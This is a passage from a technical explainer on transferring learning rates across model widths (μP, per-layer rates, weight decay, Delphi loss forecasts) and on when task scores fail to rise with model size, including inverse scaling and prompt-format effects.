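| Output layer | 1/n | 1/n² | η | ηP/n |
| Normalization gains | – | – | η | η |

μP also divides the attention logits by d, the length of each query and key, where SP divides them by √d. Some authors write μP in an equivalent form, for example with a multiplier on the output instead of smaller initial output weights.

In Lingle's experiments, P was 128 and the best base rate η was 2⁻⁶. At width 2,048, the embeddings therefore trained at 2⁻⁶ and the hidden and output layers at 2⁻¹⁰. The best single rate under SP at that width was 2⁻¹², which is 1/4 of μP's hidden rate and 1/64 of its embedding rate.

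### Tests up to 10 billion parameters

*Tensor Programs V* reports the widest test. It widened a four-layer μP transformer from 256 to 32,768 units without changing any other setting. Wider models generally had lower training loss throughout, though the paper used only one seed at each width. Its SP models broke this pattern at width 2,048, even at a low learning rate.

Lingle's μP models used the same data and number of steps as the SP models described earlier. These are their validation losses:

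| Base learning rate | Width 128 | Width 512 | Width 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁻¹⁰ | 3.846 | 3.114 | 2.711 |
| 2⁻⁸ | 3.743 | 2.993 | 2.553 |
| 2⁻⁶ | **3.695** | **2.953** | **2.511** |
| 2⁻⁴ | 3.884 | 3.221 | 2.563 |
| 2⁻² | 4.143 | 3.506 | 3.244 |

The same base rate is best at all three widths. Each increase in width also lowers the loss at every base rate, so the larger model is better even when the rate is poorly chosen. At the highest rate, which is 16 times the best one, the loss is sensitive to how the output layer is initialized. When Lingle gave that layer its usual SP initialization, the widest model's loss at this rate rose from 3.244 to 7.471. The same change made almost no difference at the best rate.

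In a larger experiment, Lingle trained 12-layer models with widths from 128 to 8,192 on 190 billion tokens each. The smallest had about 2 million parameters, excluding embeddings, and the largest about 10 billion. With learning rates spaced by a factor of four, the best base rate was 2⁻⁶ at every size. A finer search showed a slight drift, with 2⁻⁵ best for the two largest models. Training the largest model at the smallest model's best rate gave a loss of 2.167, compared with 2.161 at its own best rate. This difference of 0.006 is much smaller than the largest model's improvement of almost 0.3 over the next largest, which had 600 million parameters.

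Transfer failed in some of Lingle's variations on the μP recipe. The table shows what copying the best rate from width 128 would have cost at width 2,048:

| Variation | Best base rate at width 128 | Loss at width 2,048 with that rate | Best loss at width 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainable gain for each unit | 2⁻⁴ | 2.605 | 2.553 |
| One trainable gain per normalization layer | 2⁻⁴ | 2.542 | 2.525 |
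| SP's attention scale | 2⁻⁸ | 2.555 | 2.525 |
| Weight decay of 0.1 | 2⁻⁸ | 2.535 | 2.502 |
| Lion optimizer | 2⁻¹⁰ | 2.519 | 2.511 |

These failures are mild. The worst raises the loss by 0.052, and the widest model still easily beats the narrower ones. Under standard parameterization, by contrast, copying the best learning rate from width 128 raised the widest model's loss from 2.574 to 7.247.

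Two of the failures probably have little to do with width. For Lion, which moves every weight by the same amount at each step, transfer worked again when Lingle averaged three seeds at width 128. The attention scale should not have affected transfer in theory, because d was 128 at every width and the two scales differ only by a constant factor of about 11. Averaging three seeds did not restore transfer here, but averaging and 32-bit precision together did, so rounding errors in the narrow model are a likely cause.

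A more systematic explanation for the weight decay result is that common software libraries multiply the weight decay by the learning rate, so μP weakens it in the hidden layers of wider models. "Independent" weight decay shrinks the weights by the same fraction per step regardless of the layer's learning rate. With independent decay of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, Lingle found the same best base rate at all three widths. At 10⁻³ the best rate differed between widths, and copying it from width 128 to 512 raised the loss from 2.997 to 3.312.

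### Standard initialization with per-layer rates

Everett and colleagues asked whether μP needs its special initialization at all. Their preferred recipe keeps SP's initial weights but gives each type of layer the learning rate

η · γ · (n/1,024)^−c

where c is 0 for the embedding layer and 1 for the hidden and output layers. These are the same exponents as in μP. The constant γ differs between the three types of layer, and the team tuned all three constants at width 1,024 and reused them at other sizes.

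They compared recipes in eight-layer transformers trained with Adam for 50,000 steps, or about 6.6 billion tokens, without weight decay. They retuned η at every width. At 26.8 billion parameters, the losses were:

| Learning rates | SP | μP |
|---|---|---|
| One rate for all layers | 2.625 | 2.727 |
| Per-layer rates | 2.576 | 2.646 |
| Per-layer rates with tuned constants | 2.572 | 2.599 |

Per-layer learning rates lowered the SP model's loss by 0.049 compared with the best single learning rate for that size. With tuned constants for both, SP's loss was 0.027 lower than μP's, and an SP model with 15.3 billion parameters had a lower loss than the μP model with 26.8 billion.

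This reverses an earlier result from *Tensor Programs V*, where a 6.7-billion-parameter μP model outperformed its SP counterpart. Everett and colleagues consider that comparison unfair because the μP model had per-layer learning rates and several constants tuned at small scale, while the SP model had one learning rate for all layers and default constants. Comparing the last μP entry in the table with the first SP entry reproduces the earlier result, with μP ahead by 0.026.

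A modest difference in the recipe was enough for the smaller model to beat the larger one, because the larger model's expected advantage was small. The largest models were trained on only about a quarter of a token per parameter, and adding parameters without adding data brings small gains. According to the corrected formula of Besiroglu and colleagues, growing from 15.3 to 26.8 billion parameters should lower the loss by about 0.025.

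*Tensor Programs V* had also presented μP as the only parameterization that allows hyperparameter transfer across width. But in the experiments by Everett and colleagues, the best η fell as n^−0.05 under SP with per-layer rates and as n^−0.06 under μP. Either exponent lowers the best rate by only about a quarter between widths of 128 and 16,384.

The recipe is specific to Adam. When Everett and colleagues multiplied each Adam update by the size of the weights, as Adafactor does, SP reached a loss of 2.580 with a single learning rate and 2.613 with the per-layer rules for that optimizer. The tuned constants raised the loss further, to 2.675. They also found that the exponents probably need to be steeper when larger models train on more data.

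Evidence from image experiments is conflicting. Haas and colleagues found that the best base rate for this recipe fell with width, possibly because there were few classes. But when Kalra and Barkeshli trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-100, SP with a constant learning rate in the input layer transferred as well as μP, and changing the output initialization had little effect. The two results may not contradict each other, because CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10 and the two studies used different kinds of networks.

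### Sixteen recipes between SP and μP

Kalra and Barkeshli tried to identify which part of μP causes its advantage. Their version of SP already divides the learning rate by n in every layer, so its hidden and output layers train at μP's rates. The four remaining differences are the learning rate of the embedding, the learning rate of the normalization gains, the initial output weights and the attention scale. They tested all 16 combinations of these settings, with up to 20 learning rates and eight weight decays at each of eight widths.

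To compare them, they first modeled how the loss depends on width and learning rate:

L = L∞ + A/n^α + ½·C·n^γ·(ν − ν*)²

Here ν is the base-2 logarithm of the learning rate, and ν* is its best value at width n. The first two terms describe the loss of a well-tuned model, which falls towards L∞ as the model widens. The last term is the loss added when ν differs from ν*. If γ is positive, the same difference adds more loss in a wider network.

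They drew three measures from this model. The first is the prediction error, the average squared difference between the formula and the measured losses. The second is the loss that a recipe would reach at infinite width, compared with the best recipe tested. The third, κ, describes what happens to someone who copies a narrow network's best rate. Suppose the best ν at width n differs from its limit by an amount proportional to n^−β. The penalty for copying it then scales as n^(γ−2β), the improvement still available from width scales as n^−α, and their ratio scales as n^κ, with

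κ = α − 2β + γ

If κ is negative, the penalty becomes small relative to the benefit of width. Sakai and Imaizumi make the same comparison in their theory of linear networks.

SP did surprisingly well on two of the three measures. Its projected loss at infinite width was only slightly worse than μP's, and κ was clearly negative for both, at −3.5 for SP and −2.6 for μP. But SP's prediction error was roughly three times μP's 0.0034, because its losses were erratic near the best rate. These are squared errors, so the typical miss in loss was about 0.06 for μP and 0.10 for SP. An engineer using SP would therefore have more trouble finding the best rate from small runs, even though a good rate exists at every width.

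A constant embedding rate, the change that had cured SP's instabilities, also closed this gap, and SP then matched μP on all three measures. The other changes mattered less or had mixed effects:

- Smaller initial output weights made almost no difference to SP. Kalra and Barkeshli suggest that warmup moves training into flatter regions early on, whatever the initialization.
- Faster training of the normalization gains made SP's prediction error about ten times larger, although this recipe had the lowest projected loss at infinite width. Slowing the gains under μP did little harm.
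- Changing only the attention scale made transfer fragile in both directions, with κ at 0.5 for SP with μP's scale and 0.9 for μP with SP's scale. Each head had 64 entries at every width, so the two scales differed by a constant factor of 8, and the theory of width does not predict this result.

The early steps mattered most in the experiments described above that switched the embedding learning rate partway through training. Kalra and Barkeshli also froze the embeddings at their random starting values. Both recipes did worse, so the later layers could not make up for an untrained embedding layer.

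The embedding layer becomes the bottleneck only when an engineer lowers the single learning rate shared by all layers to keep the other layers stable as width grows. If an SP model uses the same rate at every width, its embedding rate is already constant, so the result doesn't support raising it. Kalra and Barkeshli add that models sharing one matrix between the embedding and output layers would also need a 1/n multiplier on the output.

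Kalra and Barkeshli tested only 12-layer transformers with up to about a billion parameters, trained with AdamW on one dataset, with one seed per configuration. Their κ values also depend on how they fit β. When the best learning rate hardly changes with width, a β near zero and a very large β fit the data about equally well. They choose the large value and cap it at 2, which makes κ strongly negative.

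### Weight decay takes over

Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, look at the hidden and output layers and reach a different conclusion. They measure each update relative to what is already there. For a layer with weights W and output Y,

‖ΔY‖/‖Y‖ = R · ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖

where R, the alignment ratio, compares how strongly the update and the weights each align with the incoming activations. μP assumes that R grows like √n. To keep the relative change in Y the same at every width, the relative change in W then has to fall like 1/√n, and μP's learning rates achieve this at the start of training.

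In the Llama-style language models that Kosson and colleagues trained, R soon dropped to about 1 at every width. After that, wider networks needed relative weight updates as large as those in narrow ones, but μP's lower learning rate made their updates too small.

Independent weight decay corrects this. Updates from Adam make the weights grow and weight decay shrinks them, until the two effects balance. At that point, ‖W‖ is proportional to √(η/λ) and the size of an update is proportional to η, so the relative update is proportional to √(ηλ). Take a network 16 times wider than the tuned one, with its hidden learning rate divided by 16:

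- With standard weight decay, λ stays the same, and the relative update settles at a quarter of its size in the narrow network.
- With independent weight decay, λ is in effect 16 times larger, so ηλ does not change and neither does the relative update.

In experiments with up to a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, the best base learning rate transferred well with independent weight decay and poorly with standard weight decay. Training with no weight decay fell between the two. Without weight decay, the weights keep growing until their size is proportional to the learning rate, which also makes the relative updates more similar across widths. This may explain why Everett and colleagues saw good transfer without it.

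On this account, μP's lower rates are useful mainly as an extra warmup. In a simplified model with a constant learning rate, the relative update in a network m times wider starts at 1/m of the size it would have without μP's scaling, and after t steps it has reached the fraction

1/√(1 + (m² − 1)(1 − ηλ)^(2t))

With m = 16 and ηλ = 0.0004, this is 1/16 at the start and reaches 1/2 after about 5,600 steps. The real networks caught up sooner than the formula predicts.

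To test the idea, Kosson and colleagues removed μP's scaling from the learning rate and changed the warmup instead. Linear warmup over the first 10% or even 50% of training did not give good transfer. Transfer was good when they added an exponential warmup that started at 1/m and lasted half the run, although high learning rates were still somewhat less stable than with μP. In image-classification networks, the extra warmup was unnecessary, but independent weight decay still gave much better transfer than standard decay.

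### Where the accounts agree and conflict

The three explanations concern nearly the same recipe, though they seem to conflict. Kosson and colleagues call their method μP, but it combines SP's initialization and attention with the per-layer learning rates of Everett and colleagues. Kalra and Barkeshli's best modification of SP uses those same rates for the embedding, hidden and output layers, and differs mainly in training the normalization gains more slowly.

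The groups also agree with Lingle that language models do not need μP's smaller initial output weights. The groups' explanations for the benefit of per-layer learning rates are compatible because they apply to different layers. A constant embedding rate prevents the embeddings from learning too slowly, and lower hidden and output rates prevent large changes before alignment has weakened. Both effects are strongest early in training.

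The main disagreement is over weight decay. Kosson and colleagues treat it as central to transfer, but Kalra and Barkeshli found that their most stable recipes transferred without it, and that no amount of it made the unstable ones as predictable. In runs with the same number of steps, stronger weight decay also raised the projected loss at infinite width, by about 1 at the highest settings. Kalra and Barkeshli kept ηλ constant across widths, as independent weight decay does, so the type of decay cannot explain the disagreement. Their runs lasted 10,000 steps, about half as many as the 20-billion-token runs of Kosson and colleagues, which left less time for the effects of weight decay to replace those of the initial settings.

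Neither account settles what to do when data grows with model size. At 20 tokens per parameter, Kalra and Barkeshli found that the choice of recipe made little difference to the projected loss, provided training was stable. But as they increased weight decay, κ rose towards zero for most recipes, so widening the network no longer made errors in the learning rate matter less. Keeping ηλ constant is probably the wrong rule here, because the number of steps grows as n².

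### Fitted rules for weight decay and other settings

Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, measured how weight decay should change with the length of a run. AdamW's weights behave roughly like a running average of past updates with a memory of 1/(ηλ) steps. A run on D tokens with batches of B tokens takes D/B steps, so the memory lasts for a fraction

τ = B/(ηλD)

of the run. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, the memory is 10,000 steps, so τ is 1 in a run of 10,000 steps and 0.1 in a run of 100,000.

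For a given model and amount of data, Bergsma and colleagues confirmed that the best λ is proportional to the batch size, which keeps τ constant. When model size and data both changed, the best τ followed a power law in tokens per parameter, so engineers can estimate λ for a large run in advance. If tokens per parameter and batch size stay constant, τ should too. D then grows like n², so ηλ has to fall like 1/n². In a preliminary test by Kalra and Barkeshli, this rule reduced the drift in the best learning rate, but the shape of the loss curve around the optimum still changed with width.

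Fitted laws like these are closer to μP than they look. As Kalra and Barkeshli point out, anyone who has fitted a power law for the best learning rate can divide it out and obtain a base rate that stays roughly constant. The rule must still hold beyond the sizes used to fit it, and extrapolating a fitted rule is risky because no derivation supports it. The risk with a theoretical rule is that its assumptions may fail during training, as Kosson and colleagues found for μP.

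### Delphi

The strongest published test of such rules at large scale comes from Marin, the open project whose 32-billion-parameter run needed a repair partway through. The project had earlier tried μP for scaling laws, and Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* describes it as "not worth it compared to our heuristic version."

Its later scaling suite, Delphi, returned to transfer rules from the μP family. Marin's *About Delphi* describes a recipe that turns a compute budget into a full set of model and training settings. It combines several of the corrections that other groups had tested separately:

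- The attention layers use query-key normalization from the start.
- Learning rates follow transfer rules in the style of CompleteP, which cover depth as well as width.
- The learning rate also falls with the number of training tokens T, in proportion to (2.5 billion/T)^0.3.
- The optimizer, AdamH, keeps the overall size of each projection matrix at its initial value.

The last item replaces weight decay. If ‖W‖ is fixed, the relative update depends only on the size of the update, and the norm doesn't drift slowly towards a balance between growth and decay. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* proposes HyperP, a recipe that uses the same kind of constraint. HyperP's correction for training length is also nearly the same, with an exponent of 0.32.

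The suite ranges from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations. At each of several budgets, the team trained models of different sizes to find the best one, including some with very lopsided ratios of tokens to parameters. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, for example, is the page for a model with about one token per parameter. The largest model has 25 billion parameters, 51 layers and a width of 5,376, and it trained on 628 billion tokens. For a run of that length, the token rule lowers the learning rate from its reference value by a factor of 5.2, while HyperP's exponent would lower it by a factor of 5.9.

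The team published a forecast of the largest model's final loss before training it, using 300 times less compute than the run required. The forecast was accurate to within 0.2%. On a loss of 2.25, that would be an error of less than 0.005, which is smaller than the increase in loss from any of the transfer failures in Lingle's table. An unsuitable learning rate at the final size would probably have pushed the loss well above the forecast.

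A successful forecast does not prove that the recipe is the best available. If a setting were slightly wrong at every size in a regular way, the fitted curve would include its effect and the forecast could still be accurate. The forecast also tests the whole recipe at once, so it cannot show how much each correction contributed, and it provides little evidence about ordinary SP with a single learning rate.

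The team has since repeated the exercise, this time with a mixture-of-experts model. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the model has 129 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active for each token, and used the same compute budget as the largest Delphi model. The team predicted a loss of 2.252 before the run began, and the final loss was lower.

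## Does performance on tasks rise steadily with model size?

Average performance across many tasks usually rises with model size. Scores on a single task often rise less regularly, and larger models do worse on some tasks. Most known declines occur in models that trained normally, and come from the task, the prompt or the scoring. A bad training setting lowers task scores mainly by raising the loss, although a few experiments have found that models with the same loss can differ in ability.

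### How often scores follow a predictable curve

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. In their main search for good configurations they fixed the learning rate at 3 × 10⁻³ and tuned the model's shape, batch size and warmup instead. They then compared each model's loss L on held-out web text with its average error on 17 tasks. The results lay close to the curve

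error = a − b·e^(−cL)

where a, b and c are fitted constants. Using models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, they predicted the average error of the 6.9-billion-parameter models. The predictions missed by 0.05%, 0.14% and 2.9% of the true value for three different training datasets.

Predictions for single tasks were far worse. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene, they missed by 26% to 82%. An average is easier to predict because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. The team had chosen the 17 tasks for their clear signal, requiring at least one model with 154 million parameters to score 10 points above chance on each. Precision also depended on including a fairly large model in the fit. Without the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the best prediction missed by 10.6% instead of 0.05%.

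Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, separately classified all 46 tasks from that project. On 18 of them (39%), scores improved smoothly along a curve of the expected form. On the other 28, scores got worse as the loss fell, changed direction, fluctuated heavily, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then jumped.

Lourie and colleagues plotted scores against loss rather than model size, so the 61% counts tasks where scores did not follow loss predictably, not tasks where larger models did worse than smaller ones. A sudden jump in scores counts as unpredictable even though the better models score higher. A task that is too hard for every model in the study may show no trend.

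The shape of the curve also depended on the experiment. Lourie and colleagues compared ten of the tasks with results from a second project that had trained its own models. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday reasoning, scores changed direction in the first project but improved steadily in the second. The projects formatted the task differently, and the first offered fewer answer choices. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, the trend appeared only in the first project, because the second project's models covered too narrow a range of losses to show it.

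Some of the irregularity follows patterns that a more flexible method can learn. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to predict a model's later accuracy from its earlier accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error across 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a fitted S-shaped curve.

### How scoring shapes the curve

A strict scoring rule can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and earns credit only if all ten are right. If a model gets each token right with probability 0.5, it succeeds about 0.1% of the time. At 0.8 it succeeds about 11% of the time, and at 0.95 about 60%.

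Multiple-choice scores can fall even when a larger model gives the correct answer a higher probability. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 0.30 and the most likely wrong option 0.25, and a larger model gives them 0.40 and 0.45. The larger model's loss on the correct answer is lower, 0.92 instead of 1.20, but it picks the wrong option and scores zero.

Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, attribute much of the erratic behavior on single tasks to prompt formats and scoring rules. They trained 255 models, with hyperparameters set by rules based on width and compute, and tested several ways of presenting MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions:

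| Format | Variation explained by scale | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Options shown, model picks a letter | 28% | 82.0% |
| No options shown, each answer scored as a continuation | 68% | 57.7% |
| Options shown, letter and answer text scored together | 61% | 81.3% |

Accuracy in the last format was nearly as high as in the first, and scores followed scale much more closely. A task whose scores look unpredictable in one format may therefore follow scale fairly regularly in another.

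All-or-nothing scoring probably does not explain every irregular curve. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that accuracy on MMLU stayed near 25%, the level of random guessing, until pretraining loss fell to about 2.2. The probability of the correct answer, a continuous measure, began to rise at about the same loss. A different prompt format might still have revealed earlier progress.

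### Tasks on which larger models did worse

Larger models also do worse on some tasks for reasons unrelated to unstable training. An early example of this inverse scaling came from TruthfulQA, a set of more than 800 questions that people often answer wrongly because of popular misconceptions. Larger language models generally answered fewer of these questions correctly than smaller ones did.

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people write, including their mistakes. If 70% of the web pages that answer a question repeat a myth, the prediction with the lowest loss gives the myth a probability of 70%. A model that predicts the web perfectly and picks the most likely answer will then be wrong every time, while a weak model that never learned the myth may be right by luck.

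In 2022, researchers including Ameya Prabhu of the University of Oxford wanted to study inverse scaling but struggled to find examples, so they launched the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest with a top award of up to $100,000. According to Communications of the ACM's *Bigger, Not Necessarily Better*, no entry won first or second prize because none demonstrated serious enough real-world consequences. Eleven entries won third prizes of $5,000 each.

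The organizers traced the winning tasks to four causes. Models imitated undesirable training data, as in TruthfulQA; followed familiar patterns from training despite instructions in the prompt not to; solved an easier task that resembled the real one; or picked up a misleading pattern from the examples in the prompt.

Hindsight neglect, one of the contest tasks, shows how examples can mislead a model. The prompt describes a bet, and the model has to answer whether it was worth taking. For instance, a player might have a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $10. The expected result is a loss of $89, so the right answer is no, even if the player happened to win. The prompt begins with examples that are all answered correctly, but in them every good bet wins and every bad bet loses. The outcome alone therefore predicts the answers as well as the expected value does. In the test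 question, the outcome does not match the expected value.

*Agentic Large Language Models* shows that scores on this task start near random guessing and fall below it at around 10²² operations of training compute. The same happens on repetitive algebra, another task with correct but misleading examples. Scores fell well below chance because the models consistently applied the wrong rule, which smaller models may not have been able to detect in the examples. A model damaged by unstable training would tend to guess, which would keep its score near chance.

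A similar effect appears with the word "few". James Michaelov and Benjamin Bergen tested models on more than 900 sentences, including "few squirrels gather nuts" and "few squirrels gather nails". The models were poor at predicting sensible endings after "few", and larger ones were worse. Michaelov thinks larger models understand the word at least as well as smaller ones, but associate squirrels more strongly with nuts.

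Some of these declines reversed in still larger models. *On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Wei and colleagues extended the range of model sizes in follow-up work and found that many of the curves were U-shaped. A single worked example or a prompt to reason step by step also reduced some of the failures. One plausible reason for the U-shape is that medium-sized models can do only the easier, distracting task, while larger ones can also do the intended task and recognize which one the prompt calls for. But Prabhu told Communications of the ACM that only some of the tasks showed this recovery.

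### Declines on ordinary benchmarks

The contest tasks were designed to expose failures, so they provide little evidence of how often larger models do worse in ordinary use. Saxena and colleagues looked for declines on eight standard benchmarks for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They tested 19 models from four families and compared every pair within a family on each type of question. In 375 of 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%, the smaller model answered at least five more questions correctly than the larger one.

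In 87% of the affected combinations of model family and question type, accuracy both rose and fell as size increased, instead of falling steadily. Chance explains some of the 375 cases, since only 133 were statistically significant even before correcting for the large number of comparisons. But some differences were too large to be due to chance. In one family, a 30-billion-parameter model got 30 questions about detecting altered images wrong that a 2-billion-parameter model got right, and it got none right that the smaller model got wrong. Thirteen question types also showed declines in at least three of the four families.

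These results do not establish the cause, because the models are public releases, and data, fine-tuning and image processing may differ between sizes of the same family. The comparison also does not show whether each size had a suitable learning rate. Total size is an imperfect measure too, because that 30-billion-parameter model is a mixture of experts that uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token. When the team excluded such models, 193 cases remained.

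### What limits on answer length changed

Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, tested 31 released models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks. On 115 problems (7.7%), models with at most 10 billion parameters were more accurate on average than models with at least 70 billion, by an average of 28.4 percentage points. The larger models did better on 715 problems.

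Hakim suspected that the larger models wrote too much and introduced mistakes as they did. To test this, he had three small and four large models answer the 115 problems again, with and without a length limit (50 words for mathematics, 10 for reading comprehension). The limit cut the large models' typical answer from 197 tokens to 78 and raised their accuracy from 40.2% to 66.5%. The small models' accuracy fell from 84.4% to 81.3%, so their lead shrank from 44.2 points to 14.8.

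The effect varied between benchmarks. In this table, a negative number means that the large models were ahead:

| Benchmark | Problems where small models did better | Small models' lead, no limit | Small models' lead, short answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 28 | 71.4 points | 18.8 points |
| CommonsenseQA | 29 | 56.0 points | 21.6 points |
| MMLU (science and mathematics) | 11 | 27.3 points | −15.9 points |
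| BoolQ | 34 | 23.5 points | 24.3 points |
| GSM8K (mathematics word problems) | 13 | 13.1 points | −7.7 points |

On BoolQ, short answers did not help. Hakim suggests that some elaboration is useful there because the questions require a model to combine several sentences from a passage. When the prompt asked for only the final answer, the overall gap narrowed further, to 7.8 points, but accuracy fell in both groups.

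The experiment shows that a prompt can change whether larger or smaller models score higher, and that at least some of the large models' errors did not come from a lack of ability. The samples are too small to support Hakim's stronger claim that the reversals prove large models have superior hidden capabilities. On 13 problems, a lead of 7.7 points is a difference of one problem.

The selection of problems and models also exaggerates the effect. All 115 problems were included because large models did badly on them, so any new prompt was likely to bring some improvement. Hakim chose the large models partly because they tended to write too much, and calls the reduction in the gap an upper bound. Two of the four large models, with 32 billion and 67 billion parameters, fell below the study's threshold for a large model. The experiment also did not apply the length limit to problems on which large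 models were ahead, where it might have worsened their performance.

Hakim suggests that the long answers most likely come from the fine-tuning that follows pretraining. Human raters often prefer longer answers, and larger models may learn that preference more thoroughly. Hakim did not test this hypothesis.

### An ability that peaked at a middling width

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a decline that partly depends on training settings. They trained small transformers on an artificial version of analogy. The training data describes two groups of entities with the same pattern of relations, just as planets orbit the Sun and electrons orbit a nucleus. It also includes some of the pairs of corresponding entities across the groups, but leaves out others. A model succeeds if it can fill in a missing pair from the entities' roles.

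The same data included a test of a simpler skill, chaining two known facts. For example, if Alice is Bob's mother and Bob is Carol's father, then Alice is Carol's grandmother. This skill improved consistently with model size, but analogy did not. With a fixed learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and no weight decay, models of width 64 almost never learned analogy. Models of width 128 and 256 did best, and at width 512 analogy was again harder to learn. Deeper models also did worse than shallow ones.

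The decline with depth came from the training settings. When Minegishi and colleagues tried several learning rates for the deeper models, some reached high accuracy. The researchers warn that poor results at the default rate can come from optimization rather than a limit of the architecture.

They report no such sweep for width, so the decline at 512 remains unexplained. The learning rate may have been too high for the widest model. With Adam at a fixed rate, an aligned update would have up to four times as much effect at width 512 as at 128. But the widest models showed no sign of general instability and learned to chain facts sooner than the narrow ones. In a separate test, learning rates high enough to prevent analogy also made chaining difficult, which did not happen at width 512.

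Weight decay might matter too. Values of 0.01 and 0.1 helped models learn analogy earlier, while a value of 1 prevented them from learning it without harming their ability to chain facts. A fair test of width would therefore require retuning both settings at each size. It would also require more test items, because by default only one of the ten pairs is held out for testing in each run, and the reported results average only three runs.

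The paper's analysis of the trained networks shows how a model can fit its data without learning the analogy. A successful model places the two groups in matching arrangements among its embeddings. It can then find an entity's counterpart by adding the same vector each time:

counterpart ≈ entity + f

If the arrangements do not match, no single vector f works for every pair, and the model has to memorize the pairs it has seen. In one comparison, a one-layer model developed matching arrangements and a four-layer model largely did not. Minegishi and colleagues note that larger models may reach a low training loss by memorizing pairs, without acquiring the ability.

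### Do models with equal loss have equal abilities?

If models with the same loss always had the same abilities, training faults could affect task scores only by raising the loss. A badly tuned large model would then perform like a smaller, better-tuned model that reaches the same loss on the same data.

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) call this relation the perplexity-capability correspondence (perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss). They assume it holds, relying on earlier evidence.

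Some of the best evidence comes from Du and colleagues, who trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, and 28 smaller models on 33 billion to 500 billion tokens. All the models used the same data, tokenizer and architecture. On 12 tasks in English and Chinese, scores plotted against pretraining loss fell on nearly the same curve for every model size. A small model trained for a long time scored about the same as a larger model that reached the same loss sooner.

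Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, extended the test to other training choices, using more than 6,000 checkpoints. Changing the pretraining data substantially altered the relation between pretraining loss and loss on the tasks' correct answers, while changing the model size, learning-rate schedule, learning rate or weight decay had almost no effect.

However, this evidence covers only a modest range of settings. The team tried two learning rates, 3 × 10⁻⁴ and 3 × 10⁻³, and excluded runs that did not converge, including most that used Adam instead of AdamW, so there is little evidence about badly unstable runs. Even among runs that converged, the match between loss on held-out text and loss on tasks was not exact. Two models of about 420 million parameters, a transformer and a different architecture called Mamba, both reached a loss of 2.90 on held-out text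 from their training source, but their losses on ARC-Easy were 5.73 and 5.27.

*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) found larger exceptions in tests on artificial text. Among models with equal pretraining loss, a simple classifier performed 2.0% to 6.9% better when trained on the internal activations of larger models. The training algorithm and the number of training steps after the loss converged also affected performance.

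In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained mixture-of-experts models on the same 125 billion tokens with a fixed peak learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁴. They increased the total number of parameters by adding experts, but each token still passed through the same number of parameters. As the total grew, training and validation loss fell steadily, and so did the loss on factual questions and everyday scenes. On mathematics word problems, the loss on correct answers fell at first and then rose, and accuracy sometimes declined.

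Among models with the same training loss, those that used more parameters per token did better at mathematics. Nakamura and colleagues found that changing the learning rate and initialization in models with 16 experts could open a similar gap between mathematics and factual recall. Neither reinforcement learning after pretraining nor extra computation when answering closed the gap caused by adding experts. A poor training setting may damage an ability more than one would expect from the overall loss.

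The exception may apply only to certain kinds of task. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) also varied the number of active experts in such models, and found that error on its tasks, which included tests of world knowledge, closely followed pretraining loss at every setting. This agrees with Nakamura and colleagues' results for factual recall, but not for mathematics.

The analogy experiment does not clearly contradict the correspondence between loss and task performance. Minegishi and colleagues trained on a small set of facts for 100 epochs, so a model could reach a low training loss by memorizing them. Training loss is then a poor measure of what the model can do with new facts, as in overfitting. The correspondence concerns loss on broad text that the model has not memorized, and they did not compare models matched on that kind of loss. If the held-out text contained many new analogies, a model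 that failed at them would also have a higher loss on that text.

In ordinary pretraining, though, the average loss over all tokens could easily hide such a failure. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on analogy, and a model that lacks the ability has a loss of 5 on those tokens instead of 0.5. Its average loss would be only 0.00045 higher, far less than the usual difference between two runs with different random seeds.

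## How can a tuning failure be told apart from a real limit of scale?

When a larger model does worse than a smaller one, the most direct test is to retune its settings. If it then overtakes the smaller model, poor tuning caused the failure. A real limit is harder to establish, because an untried setting might still have worked, so researchers can only rule out the ordinary causes one by one. Some checks cost almost nothing, while others need many full training runs:

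| Check | Extra training | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare loss curves across sizes | None | When the larger model fell behind | Why it fell behind |
| Coordinate check | A few steps at each width | Which layers change too much or too little as width grows | What happens later in training |
| Reproduce the failure in a small model | A few small runs | That the settings can cause the failure without the size | The cause, if the small model trains normally |
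| Repeat with new random seeds | Two or more full runs per size | Whether chance could explain the gap | Whether the settings suit either size |
| Sweep the learning rate at every size | Five or more full runs per size | Whether the larger model wins at its own best rate | Whether some other setting is wrong |

### Checks that need little training

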